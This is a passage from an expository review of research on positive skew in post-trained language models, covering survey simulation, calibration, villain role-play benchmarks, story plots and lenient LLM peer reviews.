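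The second score, Benevolence Win Rate (BWR), compares individual answers. The model scores 1 when its answer is more benevolent than the person's, 0.5 for a tie and 0 when it is less benevolent. BWR is the average of these scores, so an unbiased model gets 0.5. A model that is more benevolent 30% of the time, less benevolent 17% of the time and otherwise tied gets 0.565.

As with average sentiment, neither score reliably detects a missing minority. If the extreme answers disappear equally from both ends of the scale, BTB can still be 0 and BWR about 0.5.

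Li and colleagues refer to 18 models, but their results table lists 23. Leaving out GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4-mini, GPT-5.4-nano, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash reproduces their published averages exactly. They don't explain the omission, but it changes the averages little (see below).

| Category | Mean BTB, 18 models | Mean BTB, all 23 |
|---|---|---|
| Harm aversion | 0.066 | 0.068 |
| Social desirability | 0.059 | 0.062 |
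| Prosociality (wanting to help others) | 0.015 | 0.011 |
| Fairness optimism | 0.015 | 0.012 |
| Benevolent interpretation | 0.008 | 0.005 |
| Emotional softening | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| **All categories** | 0.027 | 0.027 |

The overall shift of 0.027 is about a tenth of a step on a question with four options. Most of it comes from social desirability and harm aversion, which each shifted by about a quarter of a step. Every model scored positive on social desirability, and all but Grok 4.1 Fast did on harm aversion. Emotional softening showed no shift. Its average win rate was 0.494, so if anything the models were slightly less soft than people. The flattening that Krasitskii and colleagues found in summaries apparently doesn't occur in multiple-choice answers.

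### Approved answers and good news

*Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling* (Chapala, Mironov and Deng, 2025), a smaller study, had already found a similar skew. It used each of three models to simulate 5,441 respondents to the 2020 American election survey. On nine questions with a socially approved answer, the study measured how much more the simulated answers leaned towards the approved answer than the real answers did, on a scale from −1 to 1. The average gap was +0.117 for Llama 3.1 70B, +0.187 for GPT-4.1-mini and +0.224 for Llama 3.1 8B. These figures aren't comparable with BTB, because on some questions the gap is the difference in how often people and the model chose the approved answer.

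The averages also hide differences between questions. Llama 3.1 70B favoured gay marriage less often than the real respondents did, which lowered its average gap without making it more accurate.

On all nine questions, the approved answer was also the more left-leaning one, so a political lean could produce the same result. That probably isn't the whole explanation, because all three models still leaned towards the approved answer on drug addiction, where left and right differed little.

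An approved answer can also be bad news. On climate change, for example, the left-leaning answer is that it is already affecting the weather. Benevolence bias therefore overlaps with positive skew but can sometimes oppose it. The models in the larger study showed little or no shift on the three categories closest to a reluctance to say negative things: benevolent interpretation, fairness optimism and emotional softening.

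### Evidence about the cause

To find out where the bias arises, Li and colleagues compared base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5. The tuned version was more benevolent at 1.5, 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, with the largest increase at 32 billion, but slightly less benevolent at 3 billion. This is fair evidence that post-training adds to the bias in one family of models, but the comparison can't separate the effect of preference training from that of training on demonstrations.

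The bias also grew with model size. The smallest Qwen3 model, with 0.6 billion parameters, was close to the human baseline, and the 32-billion model was clearly above it. The team concludes that post-training affects larger models more strongly. Noise could explain part of the trend, because a model too weak to follow the question will answer partly at random, which pulls its average towards the middle of the scale. Most people probably choose kinder answers than the midpoint, so random answers would offset a kindness bias and make the small model look accurate. Across the models from different developers, those with higher scores on a standard knowledge test were slightly less biased, although the scores explained only 16% of the variation.

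Turning on reasoning, so that the model works through the question before answering, reduced the bias in all three models the team tested (GLM-5, Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash), but a small positive shift remained in most categories.

Weeber, Hinz and colleagues (2026), in *Social Bias or Social Desirability?*, also compare how base models, chat models and people answer the same questions. In one of their four surveys, people in Germany imagined being landlords and rated, on a five-point scale, how likely they would be to invite an applicant to a viewing. They rated trans women 0.21 points lower than men who weren't trans, other things being equal. The base version of Llama 3.1 70B rated trans women 0.18 points lower, but the chat version rated them 0.05 points higher. The chat version would treat trans applicants more fairly than the people surveyed did, but it would mislead a researcher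 who used it in place of people to study discrimination.

That pair fits the theory that post-training removes unkind answers, but other pairs don't. Mistral 7B favoured trans women by 0.17 before tuning and 0.15 after. The base models also gave many unusable answers, so their results rest on less data. Weeber and colleagues suspect that words such as "trans" trigger approved behaviour that the models learned in post-training. In a separate test with ambiguous questions, most of the models still chose the stereotyped answer more often than its opposite, so their favourable answers about a named group don't carry over to every task.

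### Personas with bad intentions

The council needs simulated neighbours who object, so researchers have to know whether a model can play an unkind person. Li and colleagues rewrote their profiles to describe antisocial, selfish people who tolerate harm, and gave them to DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3-32B and GPT-4.1-mini. The new profiles lowered the scores for fairness optimism, emotional softening and benevolent interpretation. Scores for social desirability, prosociality and harm aversion never fell below the human baseline, and sometimes rose slightly.

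That is a striking failure, because the baseline is the average of everyone in the survey and these characters should fall well below it. The team concludes that models have lost some of their ability to imitate unkind people. But this doesn't fit their own finding that DeepSeek-V4-Flash, given ordinary profiles, already scored slightly below the baseline on prosociality (a BTB of −0.010 and a win rate of 0.480). It can evidently give less prosocial answers than people do, so either the malicious profiles made it kinder or the two tests were run differently. The team also didn't test any base models with these profiles, so they can't show that the models ever had the ability they are supposed to have lost.

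On the social desirability questions, a model that gives the approved answer may instead be playing the part faithfully, since a manipulative person may well tell a survey that he is honest and considerate. This explanation is weaker for harm aversion, because someone who openly tolerates harm has little reason to hide it. Whether models can write convincing fictional villains is a related but separate question, because a novelist can show a villain's malice through his actions and does not have to rely on what he chooses to say about himself, as a survey does.

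Models can describe bad motives if the prompt supplies a reason for them. Wu and Shi (2026), in *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, used a story about an insurance employee who learns that colleagues have misled customers and either reports them or keeps quiet. When people explained his behavior in their own words, 8.5% to 16.3% of them, depending on the version of the story, mentioned a wish to harm or embarrass the colleagues. Google's Gemma 4 12B mentioned such a wish in 0–1% of its explanations. When the researchers added a sentence giving the employee a grudge, the model's figure rose to 55–93%. A sentence of the same length about moving an armchair raised it to 7% at most.

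In a similar story about a doctor and a colleague's fraudulent bills, Gemma and four Claude models, including Opus 5.5, gave the doctor who reported the fraud lower ratings for malice than people did. But Gemma judged a doctor who kept quiet more harshly than people did, giving him less credit for duty and for concern for others.

A model might represent malice internally but leave it out of its answers. To check, Wu and Shi trained probes, simple programs that read a motive from Gemma's activations, and compared the readings with Gemma's ratings. The two did not differ significantly for malice and self-interest, so the probes found no hidden signal of bad motives. For duty and concern for others, the ratings were higher than the internal readings. Gemma therefore seems to overstate good motives in its answers, while its low ratings for bad motives match a weak internal signal. The internal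 reading for malice was no higher in the base model, so there is no sign that post-training weakened it, but the base model used too little of the rating scale for a proper comparison.

Models may also give few extreme answers for reasons unrelated to kindness. Ku and colleagues gave models a Taiwanese voter's answers to 28 questions and had them predict the same person's answers to 14 others. The standard deviation of the predictions was between 67% and 85% of that of the real answers. For a random forest, a conventional statistical model with no safety training, it was 72%. Any method that guesses from limited information tends to favour typical answers. When the team disabled the models' tendency to refuse requests, the spread widened in one model and narrowed in two, so at least this part of safety training doesn't have a consistent effect.

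### Correcting the answers

Rewording the prompt can reduce benevolence bias, but no wording tested removed it entirely. In three models, Li and colleagues found the most bias when the model answered as itself, less when it played a sampled person, and least when it predicted what that person would choose. Chapala and colleagues found that third-person wording reliably narrowed the gap in two of their three models. Survey designers often promise people that nobody will judge their answers, but giving GPT-4.1-mini such a promise made its answers less like those of the real respondents.

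Contrastive calibration, the method that Li and colleagues recommend, changes the probabilities after the model has produced them:

P*(a) ∝ P(a | persona) / P(a | neutral)^α

P(a | persona) is the probability that the model gives answer a when it plays a particular person, and P(a | neutral) is the probability when the prompt says only that it is a survey respondent. Dividing by P(a | neutral) removes some of the model's tendency to give certain answers regardless of persona, and α sets how much.

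Suppose a question has a kind answer and an unkind one. The model gives the kind answer a probability of 0.70 under the persona and 0.80 under the neutral prompt. With α at 0.5, the kind answer gets 0.70/√0.80, or about 0.78, and the unkind one gets 0.30/√0.20, or about 0.67. Scaling the two to add up to 1 gives the kind answer a probability of about 0.54.

| α | Probability of the kind answer |
|---|---|
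| 0 | 0.70 |
| 0.25 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 0.54 |
| 0.75 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 0.37 |

When the correction is applied at full strength, the kind answer becomes the less likely one, even though the model favoured it under both prompts. The correction overshoots because the neutral probability of 0.80 reflects both the model's bias and the fact that most people would give the kind answer. The formula has no way to separate the two, so it removes both.

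The right strength α depends on how real people answer. If 60% of people with this profile choose the kind answer, α should be about 0.32. If 70% do, the model was already right and α should be 0. The two probabilities don't show which is the case, so setting α requires human data.

For Qwen3-32B, an α of about 0.5 brought the average shift in all six categories close to zero, and at an α of 1 several categories fell below the human baseline. GPT-4.1-mini also came close to the baseline at 0.5. But the team found this value by comparing the results with human answers, and describes no test of it on other questions. A researcher who already has human answers to a question doesn't need simulated ones, so the method is useful only if an α chosen on old questions also works on new ones.

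Using a single α for every question could also do harm. Suppose a model gives a 99% chance, under both prompts, that a person will say it is wrong to beat a dog, and 99% of people do say so. With α at 0.5, calibration lowers that figure to about 91%, which raises the predicted share of people who don't say it is wrong from 1% to 9%. In DeepSeek-V4-Flash, calibration made the answers to every question less benevolent. The team counts this as a success, but the model's average for prosociality was already below the human average, so lowering it further made those answers less accurate.

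### People flatter themselves too

Even good human data may be the wrong target, because people also present themselves as better than they are in surveys. Psychologists measure this with statements that describe admirable behaviour but are rarely true of anyone, such as "I'm always willing to admit it when I make a mistake", which *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* quotes. If people claim to be kinder than they are, a model calibrated to their answers will also overstate how kind people are.

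How much this matters depends on the purpose of the simulation. Suppose 60% of people would return a lost wallet, 70% say they would, and 75% of simulated respondents say they would. The simulation is off by 5 points as a prediction of the survey result, but by 15 points as a prediction of how many people would return the wallet. The objection is therefore no defence of the models, because if people overstate their kindness in surveys, benevolence scores based on those surveys understate how far the models are from real behaviour.

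*Can Finetuing LLMs on Small Human Samples Increase Heterogeneity* (2025) points out that training text may contain survey answers that people had already made more presentable. A base model could learn to do the same from those answers before any preference training, which makes the cause of the bias harder to identify.

The methods survey researchers use to get franker answers from people may not work on models. In *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*, Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023) found that Llama 2 chat models reacted less than their base versions to changes of wording that sway people, and more than the base versions to spelling mistakes, which people ignore. Weeber and colleagues used descriptions of applicants and varied several details at once, because people who judge a whole case are less likely to notice that the survey is about prejudice. People in their landlord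 survey revealed some prejudice against both gay and trans applicants. Most of the chat models rated trans women above men, so people's franker answers were no closer to the models' answers.

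## Playing villains: the Moral RolePlay benchmark

A kind survey answer or a hopeful forecast may be accurate, but accuracy can't justify softening a villain when the user has asked for cruelty. Softening the character rarely prevents harm either. In *Identifying and Mitigating Bottlenecks in Role-Playing Agents*, Jun, Choi and colleagues (2026) had two open models play immoral characters, and a safety classifier flagged at most about 0.3% of their lines. It flagged fewer than 0.7% after the team used a method that made the characters nastier. Some limits still make sense. *RoleFUZZER* (2026), a test of how well models keep to assigned roles, includes a game villain who must stay menacing but may not voice hatred of real groups, and who must back down at once if the player says "lantern". If a villain turns considerate without any such signal, the model has played the role badly.

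Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Too Good to be Bad*, built a test of such performances called Moral RolePlay. They took scenes from well-known novels, had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro label each character's traits and moral level, and selected 800 characters, 200 at each of four levels. Paragons are virtuous, like Jean Valjean in *Les Misérables*. Flawed-but-good characters mean well but have faults or use questionable methods. Egoists put their own interests first without necessarily wishing anyone harm. Villains, such as the boy king Joffrey Baratheon, set out to hurt people. The prompt tells the model that it is an expert actor, describes the character and the scene, and asks it to write everything in the character's voice, which should make it clear that the words are not the model's own.

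Language models act as judges. They list every point where the performance contradicts the character's profile and rate each one from 1 (minor) to 5 (severe). The character's score is:

S = 5 − 0.5D − 0.1Dₘ + 0.15T

D is the sum of the ratings, Dₘ is the highest single rating, and T is the number of turns the character speaks. Longer performances get a bonus because they give the model more chances to make mistakes. Suppose a model plays a steward who is secretly robbing the old countess he works for. In six turns, he admits to the theft when nobody suspects him, which the judge rates 3, and offers to pay her back, which it rates 2. The score is 5 − 2.5 − 0.3 + 0.9, or 3.1. With the same mistakes over ten turns, it would be 3.7, and six turns without mistakes would score 5.9.

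| Average score | Paragons | Flawed but good | Egoists | Villains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All models | 3.21 | 3.14 | 2.71 | 2.62 |
| "You are playing the role of…" | 3.19 | 3.10 | 2.68 | 2.60 |
| "You are the character of…" | 3.13 | 3.08 | 2.71 | 2.61 |
| Seven models without reasoning | 3.23 | 3.14 | 2.74 | 2.59 |
| The same seven with reasoning | 3.23 | 3.09 | 2.69 | 2.57 |

Almost three-quarters of the decline came between flawed-but-good characters and egoists, so the difficulty begins with selfishness, before malice. Prompt wording made little difference. Reasoning didn't help on average, although it had reduced benevolence bias in survey answers.

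The whole decline of 0.59 points roughly equals what a character loses for one extra point of severity. Some of it may not reflect mistakes. On the ten most common traits, the average penalty was about 3.15 for paragons and 3.40 for villains, a difference of only 0.25. Yi and colleagues don't define these penalties precisely. If the penalties exclude the bonus for turns, villains may have lost the rest of the 0.59 because they had fewer turns. Publishing the number of turns at each level would settle this.

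Zhipu's GLM-4.6 played villains best, scoring 2.96, and Qwen3-Max with reasoning played them worst, scoring 2.33. Qwen3-Max with reasoning also had the largest drop in score from flawed-but-good characters to egoists, at 0.65 points, compared with 0.27 without reasoning. Across all 18 entries, villain scores had almost no correlation (about 0.04) with Chatbot Arena scores, which measure general popularity. GLM-4.6 ranked tenth on Chatbot Arena, while Claude Opus 4.1 with reasoning tied for first there but ranked 14th at playing villains.

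Yi and colleagues conclude that models with strong safety training have the most trouble playing villains, citing the Claude models. They rely on the models' reputation for the strength of that training and don't measure it. The paper gives full scores for seven models with and without reasoning. On average, the Claude entries scored 0.72 points lower on villains than on paragons, and the others scored 0.62 points lower, which is a small difference to base that claim on.

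### Hostile tone and harmful intent

When models were asked to play a schemer, they often wrote a bully instead. In one scene from a fantasy novel, Maeve, a manipulative queen, wants to get into the tower of Erawan, a secretive and suspicious king. GLM-4.6 wrote a guarded exchange of smiles and hints. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote a shouting match. Maeve insults Erawan and gives away where a key is hidden, and he shoves her and threatens to send her back in pieces. The judge deducted 16 points from Claude's scene and 8 from GLM's.

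A sentiment classifier would probably rate Claude's version as the more negative of the two, although it is the weaker portrayal. A villain who wants to ruin his brother might say, "Take the loan, I'll sign for it. What are brothers for?" That sounds warm and may bankrupt the brother, whereas "I hate you and I'll see you ruined" sounds vicious but warns him. The weaker portrayals lack deceit and manipulation, and measures of tone can fail to detect this or even count it as an improvement.

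Jun and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared parts of a character's profile. They tested five open models on scenes with three characters and measured how scores changed as more of the characters had immoral entries in a given part. Scores stayed fairly stable when the immoral entries concerned personality traits, such as extraversion, and fell most when they concerned motivations, especially goals and morals. The models could apparently portray an immoral character's personality more easily than the character's motivations.

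The evidence from individual traits is weaker. Among the negative traits of villains, Yi and colleagues found the highest penalties for "hypocritical" (3.55), "deceitful" (3.54) and "selfish" (3.52), compared with 3.33 for "cruel". That fits the case of Maeve and Erawan. But the 23 villains described as loyal had a higher average penalty (3.74), and loyal paragons (3.43) did slightly worse than manipulative villains (3.39). Penalties also vary far more between individual characters than between traits. Roger of Conté and Lilith, villains from different novels, are both malicious, cruel and manipulative, but Roger's average penalty was 3.84 and Lilith's was 1.89.

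Some of these failures may come from a habit of openness rather than a reluctance to play bad characters. "Suspicious" and "paranoid" also had high penalties (3.47 each), and playing such a character mainly requires withholding things. *Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability* (2026) describes training a fiction-writing model from a base model because assistants tend to answer directly, explain ambiguity and avoid misleading the user. These habits are good in an assistant but would spoil a con artist's lines even if the model had no objection to malice. Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues (2026) found in *StoryScope* that stories by language models explain their themes too much, which suggests that the habit extends beyond villains.

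### Safety training and its rivals

Yi and colleagues attribute the decline to safety training, but they tested no base models and report no human check of the judges, so several explanations remain possible.

A shortage of villains in the models' training text can't explain most of the decline, unless that text differs greatly from the novels used in the benchmark. Only 2.6% of characters were villains in the full collection of scenes, before the team balanced it. But egoists made up 27.5%, more than the paragons at 23.6%, and the largest drop was at the egoists. Jun and colleagues also compared 109 characters from famous works with 102 invented ones and found that familiarity made little difference.

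Biased judges are a more serious worry, since a judge with the same training as the actor may mark down convincing malice. To check for this, Jun and colleagues had three people rate a sample of scenes from two models. The human raters also gave lower scores when the characters were immoral (2.69 against 3.19 for one model, 3.39 against 3.63 for the other), but only one person rated each scene, so this is a modest check. The team also cites results from its method for making immoral characters nastier. A judge that rewarded decency should have given these characters lower scores, but one model's score for fidelity to immoral profiles rose from 6.39 to 14.38. This makes a strong bias unlikely in their judge, GPT-4o, but it isn't evidence about the judges in the earlier study.

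Immoral roles may also be inherently harder to play, as Jun and colleagues concede. A swindler has to keep track of what his victim believes, while a hero can say what he thinks. *RoleCDE* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of conflicts between a model's role and its alignment, found that the problem varied greatly between kinds of role but hardly depended on how difficult the dilemma was, which counts a little against this explanation. A direct control would be to have the judges score the novelists' own dialogue. If villains scored lower there too, the judges or the scoring would be at fault.

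To test whether a character's morality itself affects the score, Jun and colleagues rewrote moral characters as immoral ones without changing their personal details. In scenes played by a large Qwen model, the average score fell from 38.1 to 15.9. But characters who had been immoral from the start averaged 29.7, so much of the fall probably came from the rewriting, which may have produced less coherent characters. Rewriting immoral characters as moral ones raised the score by only 3.5 points.

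The best evidence about preference training comes from OLMo 3.1, an open model with published versions from each stage of training. The table gives scores for fidelity to the characters' profiles.

| Stage of training | Mostly moral casts | Mostly immoral casts | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 15.88 | 13.44 | −2.44 |
| Then preferences (DPO) | 16.67 | 7.01 | −9.66 |
| Then tasks with checkable answers | 15.24 | 7.58 | −7.66 |

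After training on demonstrations, the gap was small enough to be due to chance. After DPO it was four times as large, almost entirely because fidelity to the immoral characters fell sharply. Few studies of positivity separate these two stages, and here the change clearly came at the second. A fixed bias in the judge against wicked characters can't easily explain the change, because such a judge should have scored the villains higher once DPO made them milder.

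Preference training isn't the whole cause, though. Immoral casts already scored significantly lower before DPO on the other two measures, which rate how human the characters seem and how good the story is. Neither study tested a base model, so they can't show whether a model trained only on text would play villains as well as heroes. The same question remains open for the experiment with malicious survey personas.

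### Conflict and unhappy endings

In role-play, the prompt specifies how bad the character is, but a model writing its own story determines how much goes wrong. *Are Large Language Models Capable of Generating Human-Level Narratives?* (2024) compared the plots of stories written by people and by GPT-4. Two kinds of plot that traditionally end badly (a gradual fall, and a fall followed by a rise and another fall) made up 23.9% of the human stories and 3.0% of GPT-4's. The paper suggests RLHF as a possible cause but didn't test it. *The GPT-WritingPrompts Dataset* (2024) likewise found that GPT-3.5 wrote more positive stories than people did from the same prompts.

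In *AI-generated stories favour stability over change* (2025), GPT-4o-mini wrote 11,800 stories, 50 for each of 236 countries. Most had the same plot, in which someone in a small town settles a minor conflict by reconnecting with tradition and organising community events. The prompt asked only for a "potential" story of a given nationality, which may have led the model to write something like a tourist brochure. The study also had no human stories for comparison.

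Newer models' stories still differ from people's, though the differences are less obviously about happiness. Russell and colleagues gave five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, prompts based on 10,272 published short stories. The human writers made their protagonists' choices more morally ambiguous, while the models tended to write tidy plots with a single thread. Events in Claude's stories escalated notably little.

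In *Narrative Flattening*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) included a base model. They cut off human short stories partway through, had four versions of a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model continue them, and used a classifier to label the main emotion of each sentence. These are the approximate results for stories from *The New Yorker*.

| Continuation | Conflict | Surprise or curiosity | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
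| Original author | 20% | 21% | 29% |
| Base model | 47% | 33% | 13% |
| After all post-training | 7.5% | 13% | 45% |

Compared with the authors, the base model wrote more than twice as much conflict and the finished model less than half as much. Comparing the finished model only with its base would therefore exaggerate the shortfall, because much of the reduction corrected the base model's excess. In three other families, conflict and surprise together made up 55% to 68% of sentences in the base models and 33% to 39% in the chat models. The authors' figure was 41%, only slightly above the chat models' range.

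Li and colleagues found that sadness and warmth stayed fairly stable after the training on demonstrations, so post-training did not remove negative emotion in general. It reduced conflict in particular, which villains need to create in a story. The base model received only the text of the story, while the other models received an instruction to continue it, so the first part of the decline could be due to the prompt. But conflict kept falling in the later stages, which used the same instruction and include preference training.

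## Peer reviews written by language models

A peer reviewer reads a scientific paper, lists its strengths and weaknesses, and recommends whether a journal or conference should publish it. Peer review is a good test for positive skew because many papers deserve a negative verdict and human reviewers have already scored them. The papers are also by strangers, so a lenient review can't be flattery of the user's own work. Much of the evidence comes from ICLR, a large machine-learning conference that accepted about a third of its submissions in 2025 and keeps the reviews of rejected papers public.

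### Scores that barely vary

Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026), in *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, analysed more than 125,000 pairs of papers and reviews from three conferences. They used word frequencies to estimate how much of each text a language model had written, and called a review AI-assisted if the estimate was above 15%. At ICLR, 10,945 papers had both AI-assisted and other reviews. Among the papers written without AI, scores in the AI-assisted reviews were on average 0.24 points higher than in the others, on a scale from 1 to 10.

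This leniency was concentrated on weak papers. The team set aside one human review of each paper to measure its quality. When that reviewer gave the paper a 3 or less, assisted reviews averaged 0.4 to 0.5 points higher than the remaining human reviews. The gap almost disappeared for papers that reviewer scored higher.

An assisted review still reflects a person's judgment, and people who turn to a model for help may already be more lenient. To isolate the model's effect, the team had GPT-4o review 540 ICLR papers by itself, under the conference's guidelines and with no instruction to be kind or harsh. It scored nearly every paper between 6 and 7. These scores were higher than the human reviewers' scores in every quality band, and they hardly rose from the worst papers to the best.

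GPT-4o scored AI-assisted papers 2.2 points higher than human reviewers did, and other papers 1.6 points higher. The difference seems to reflect the quality of the papers rather than a preference for AI writing, because AI-assisted papers were more common among the weak submissions, where a score of 6 or 7 is furthest above the human score. Among accepted papers, GPT-4o scored both groups about 0.7 points higher than the human reviewers did.

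GPT-4o was much harsher in a different role. At ICLR, a senior researcher reads the reviews of each paper and writes a metareview with the final decision. When GPT-4o did this for 230 papers, it recommended accepting 44. The conference had accepted all of those and 63 others. So GPT-4o turns papers down when reviewers have already supplied the criticism. This counts against a general reluctance to give bad news, and suggests that the model has trouble finding faults or judging how much they matter. Sharma and colleagues offer another explanation: GPT-4o may not have known what scores ICLR papers usually get, and so set the bar too high.

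### Leniency, compression and poor judgment

A reviewer may score weak papers too high for at least three reasons. It may be lenient and raise every score, use only a narrow part of the scale (compression), or be unable to tell good papers from bad. The table gives invented scores for four papers.

| Deserved score | Lenient reviewer | Compressed scores | Poor judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 4.25 | 6 |
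| 4 | 6 | 4.75 | 2 |
| 6 | 8 | 5.25 | 8 |
| 8 | 10 | 5.75 | 4 |

All three reviewers overrate the worst paper. The lenient one still ranks the papers correctly, so an editor could subtract 2 from each score. An editor could also stretch the compressed scores back out, unless the form allows only whole numbers. In that case the scores would round to 4, 5, 5 and 6, and stretching could not separate the two middle papers. No adjustment can correct the scores in the last column, because they have no relation to what the papers deserve. The reviewer who compresses scores also underrates the best paper, and so can seem both kind to bad work and harsh to good work.

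Signal detection analysis separates leniency from poor judgment when the reviewer's only choice is whether to object. Suppose 40 of 100 papers are flawed, and three reviewers each flag those they think are flawed.

| Reviewer | Flawed papers flagged (of 40) | Sound papers flagged (of 60) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 12 | 1.5 | 0.1 |
| B | 16 | 2 | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| C | 16 | 12 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

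The method assumes that a reviewer feels some amount of doubt about each paper and objects when the doubt passes a threshold. Doubts about sound papers form one bell curve, and doubts about flawed papers form another of the same width, further up the scale. The distance between the centres of the curves is d′, which measures how well the reviewer tells the two kinds of paper apart. The criterion, c, is how far the threshold lies above the midpoint between the curves. Both are measured in standard deviations:

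d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × (z(H) + z(F))

The reviewer flags a share H of the flawed papers and a share F of the sound ones. The function z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, so that z(0.5) is 0. For reviewer A, H is 0.75 and F is 0.20, so z(H) is 0.67 and z(F) is −0.84. Then d′ is 0.67 + 0.84, or about 1.5, and c is about 0.1.

Reviewer B tells flawed papers from sound ones as well as A does but has a much higher threshold for objecting. C is much worse at telling them apart. B and C both miss 24 flawed papers, so a study that counted only missed flaws would rate them the same, although they need different remedies. If B lowered its threshold enough to catch 30 flawed papers, it would wrongly flag about 11 sound ones, while C would wrongly flag about 32 to catch the same number.

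A difference of a few papers can change these estimates noticeably. If B had flagged four sound papers instead of two, its d′ would fall from 1.6 to about 1.2.

For numerical scores, the equivalent of d′ is the difference between the average scores of good and bad papers, divided by the typical spread within each group. Adding 2 points to every score doesn't change this ratio, and squeezing all the scores towards the middle doesn't either, because it shrinks the difference and the spread by the same proportion.

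### Three providers at ICLR 2026

Newer models don't all repeat GPT-4o's pattern. For *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?*, Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez (2026) selected 300 ICLR 2026 submissions on similar topics: 100 rejected, 100 accepted as posters and 100 chosen for talks, the conference's highest category. Three models reviewed each paper with the same instructions, on ICLR's scale of even numbers from 0 to 10, where 4 is just below the acceptance threshold and 6 is just above it.

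| Reviewer | Median, rejected | Median, posters | Median, talks | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4 | 5.33 | 6.5 | 92% |
| GPT-5.4 | 4 | 6 | 6 | 79% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 | 6 | 6 | 75% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 6 | 8 | 8 | 69% |

The last column shows how often the accepted paper scored higher across all possible pairs of one accepted and one rejected paper, counting each tie as half. These percentages are provisional because they were calculated from the study's printed test statistics, which fit a sample of 150 papers rather than 300.

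Gemini scored all three groups significantly higher than people did. It gave 16 rejected papers a score of 8, which neither of the other models gave to any rejected paper. This leniency alone would not affect the ranking, but Gemini also ranked the fewest pairs correctly. The percentages of pairs ranked correctly convert to a d′ of about 1.1 for GPT-5.4, 1.0 for Claude and 0.7 for Gemini. With so few papers, some of the difference between models could be chance.

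GPT-5.4 and Claude gave rejected papers scores no higher than people did, and gave papers accepted as talks lower scores than people did. People scored the talks significantly higher than the posters, but no model did. This pattern resembles compression of the scores into a narrower range, and no model ever gave a 0 or a 10.

However, the comparison on the best papers is biased against the models. ICLR chose these papers for talks partly because the same human reviewers had scored them highly, so the group includes some that happened to draw generous reviewers. A new set of human reviewers would probably have scored them lower too. All three models are chat models, so the differences between them suggest that post-training doesn't have to produce a lenient reviewer. The study included no base models, so it couldn't test the effect of post-training.

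### Praise, criticism and the final score

Fichtl, Ellinger and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities*, looked at the text of reviews as well as the scores. They had three models each review 50 ICLR 2026 submissions in the versions the conference's reviewers had seen, before the authors could correct any faults. They then searched the reviews for phrases of praise or recommendation, such as "highly recommend" and "significant contribution".

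| Reviewer | Reviews with such a phrase | Average words | Weaknesses per strength | Score, accepted papers | Score, rejected papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 44 of 192 (23%) | 454 | 2.3 | 5.18 | 3.65 |
| GPT-5 | 16 of 50 (32%) | 3,447 | 1.6 | 7.29 | 6.41 |
| Qwen3-VL | 21 of 50 (42%) | 2,579 | 0.8 | 7.95 | 7.86 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 47 of 50 (94%) | 1,893 | 0.6 | 8.00 | 8.03 |

The models' reviews are four to eight times as long as the human ones, so each has more chances to include a stock phrase. If people wrote at the models' lengths and kept using such phrases at the same rate per word, roughly 86% of their reviews would contain one at GPT-5's length, 77% at Qwen's and 66% at Llama's. This crude calculation suggests that only Llama used the phrases at a higher rate than people did. A search for phrases also counts denials of praise, such as "not a significant contribution",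 as praise.

The scores show clearer differences. The equivalent of d′ is about 1.5 for people, 0.9 for GPT-5, 0.1 for Qwen and −0.1 for Llama, calculated from the averages and spreads that Fichtl and colleagues report. GPT-5 was lenient but could partly tell the papers apart, and its scores correlated with the human averages at 0.62. Lowering its scores by a fixed amount would make them more useful. Qwen's and Llama's scores contained almost no information about which papers ICLR accepted.

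The instructions probably contributed to some of the leniency. The models used a different scale from ICLR's reviewers and were instructed to use 4 (borderline reject) and 5 (borderline accept) sparingly. Human reviewers gave these papers an average score of 4.3. To reject a paper mildly without using 4, a model had to give it a 3, for which the scale's examples included technical flaws and weak evaluation. In the three-provider study, where the models could freely choose a score just below the standard, GPT-5.4 gave rejected papers a median of 4. The models and procedures also differed in other ways, so this comparison doesn't show how much the scale mattered. Nor does the scale explain Llama's average score of 8, which meant "strong accept".

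GPT-5 included serious criticisms in its reviews. Another model, GPT-5.5, split the human reviews into separate concerns and sorted them by seriousness. GPT-5's reviews included 46% of the concerns that GPT-5.5 classed as essential, compared with 12% of the minor ones. Yet GPT-5 still gave rejected papers an average score of 6.4, between a weak accept and an accept. This resembles softening, because the faults appear in the text but are given little weight in the score. The review form had a separate field for weaknesses, though, so the experiment doesn't show whether GPT-5 would mention weaknesses without being asked.

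### Acceptance is a weak yardstick

Human reviewers often disagree. *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (Zhu, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment at NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference, in which two committees judged the same papers. One committee would have rejected about 57% of the papers that the other accepted. Reviewers also notice different weaknesses. By Fichtl and colleagues' measure, one human review of an ICLR paper included on average only 27% of the weaknesses that the paper's other reviewers raised. For papers in the journal *Nature Communications*, the average was 14%.

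Using conference decisions as the standard also favours the human reviewers, because their scores help determine those decisions. The studies usually average several people's scores for each paper, which cancels some individual error, while each model writes a single review. The d′ figures above therefore exaggerate one person's advantage over one model.

A rejected paper may also be sound. Conferences have limited space, and many reviewers are authors competing for it, which gives them some reason to be harsh. If human reviewers score weak papers too low, a model that scores them higher could be more accurate.

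This defence justifies leniency but not scores that hardly vary. When one human reviewer rated an ICLR paper highly, the others tended to as well, while GPT-4o's scores barely changed. The human reviewers were evidently responding to something in the papers that GPT-4o missed or ignored. It may have been quality, or just fashionable topics that the reviewers all liked.

### Model judges that approve too readily

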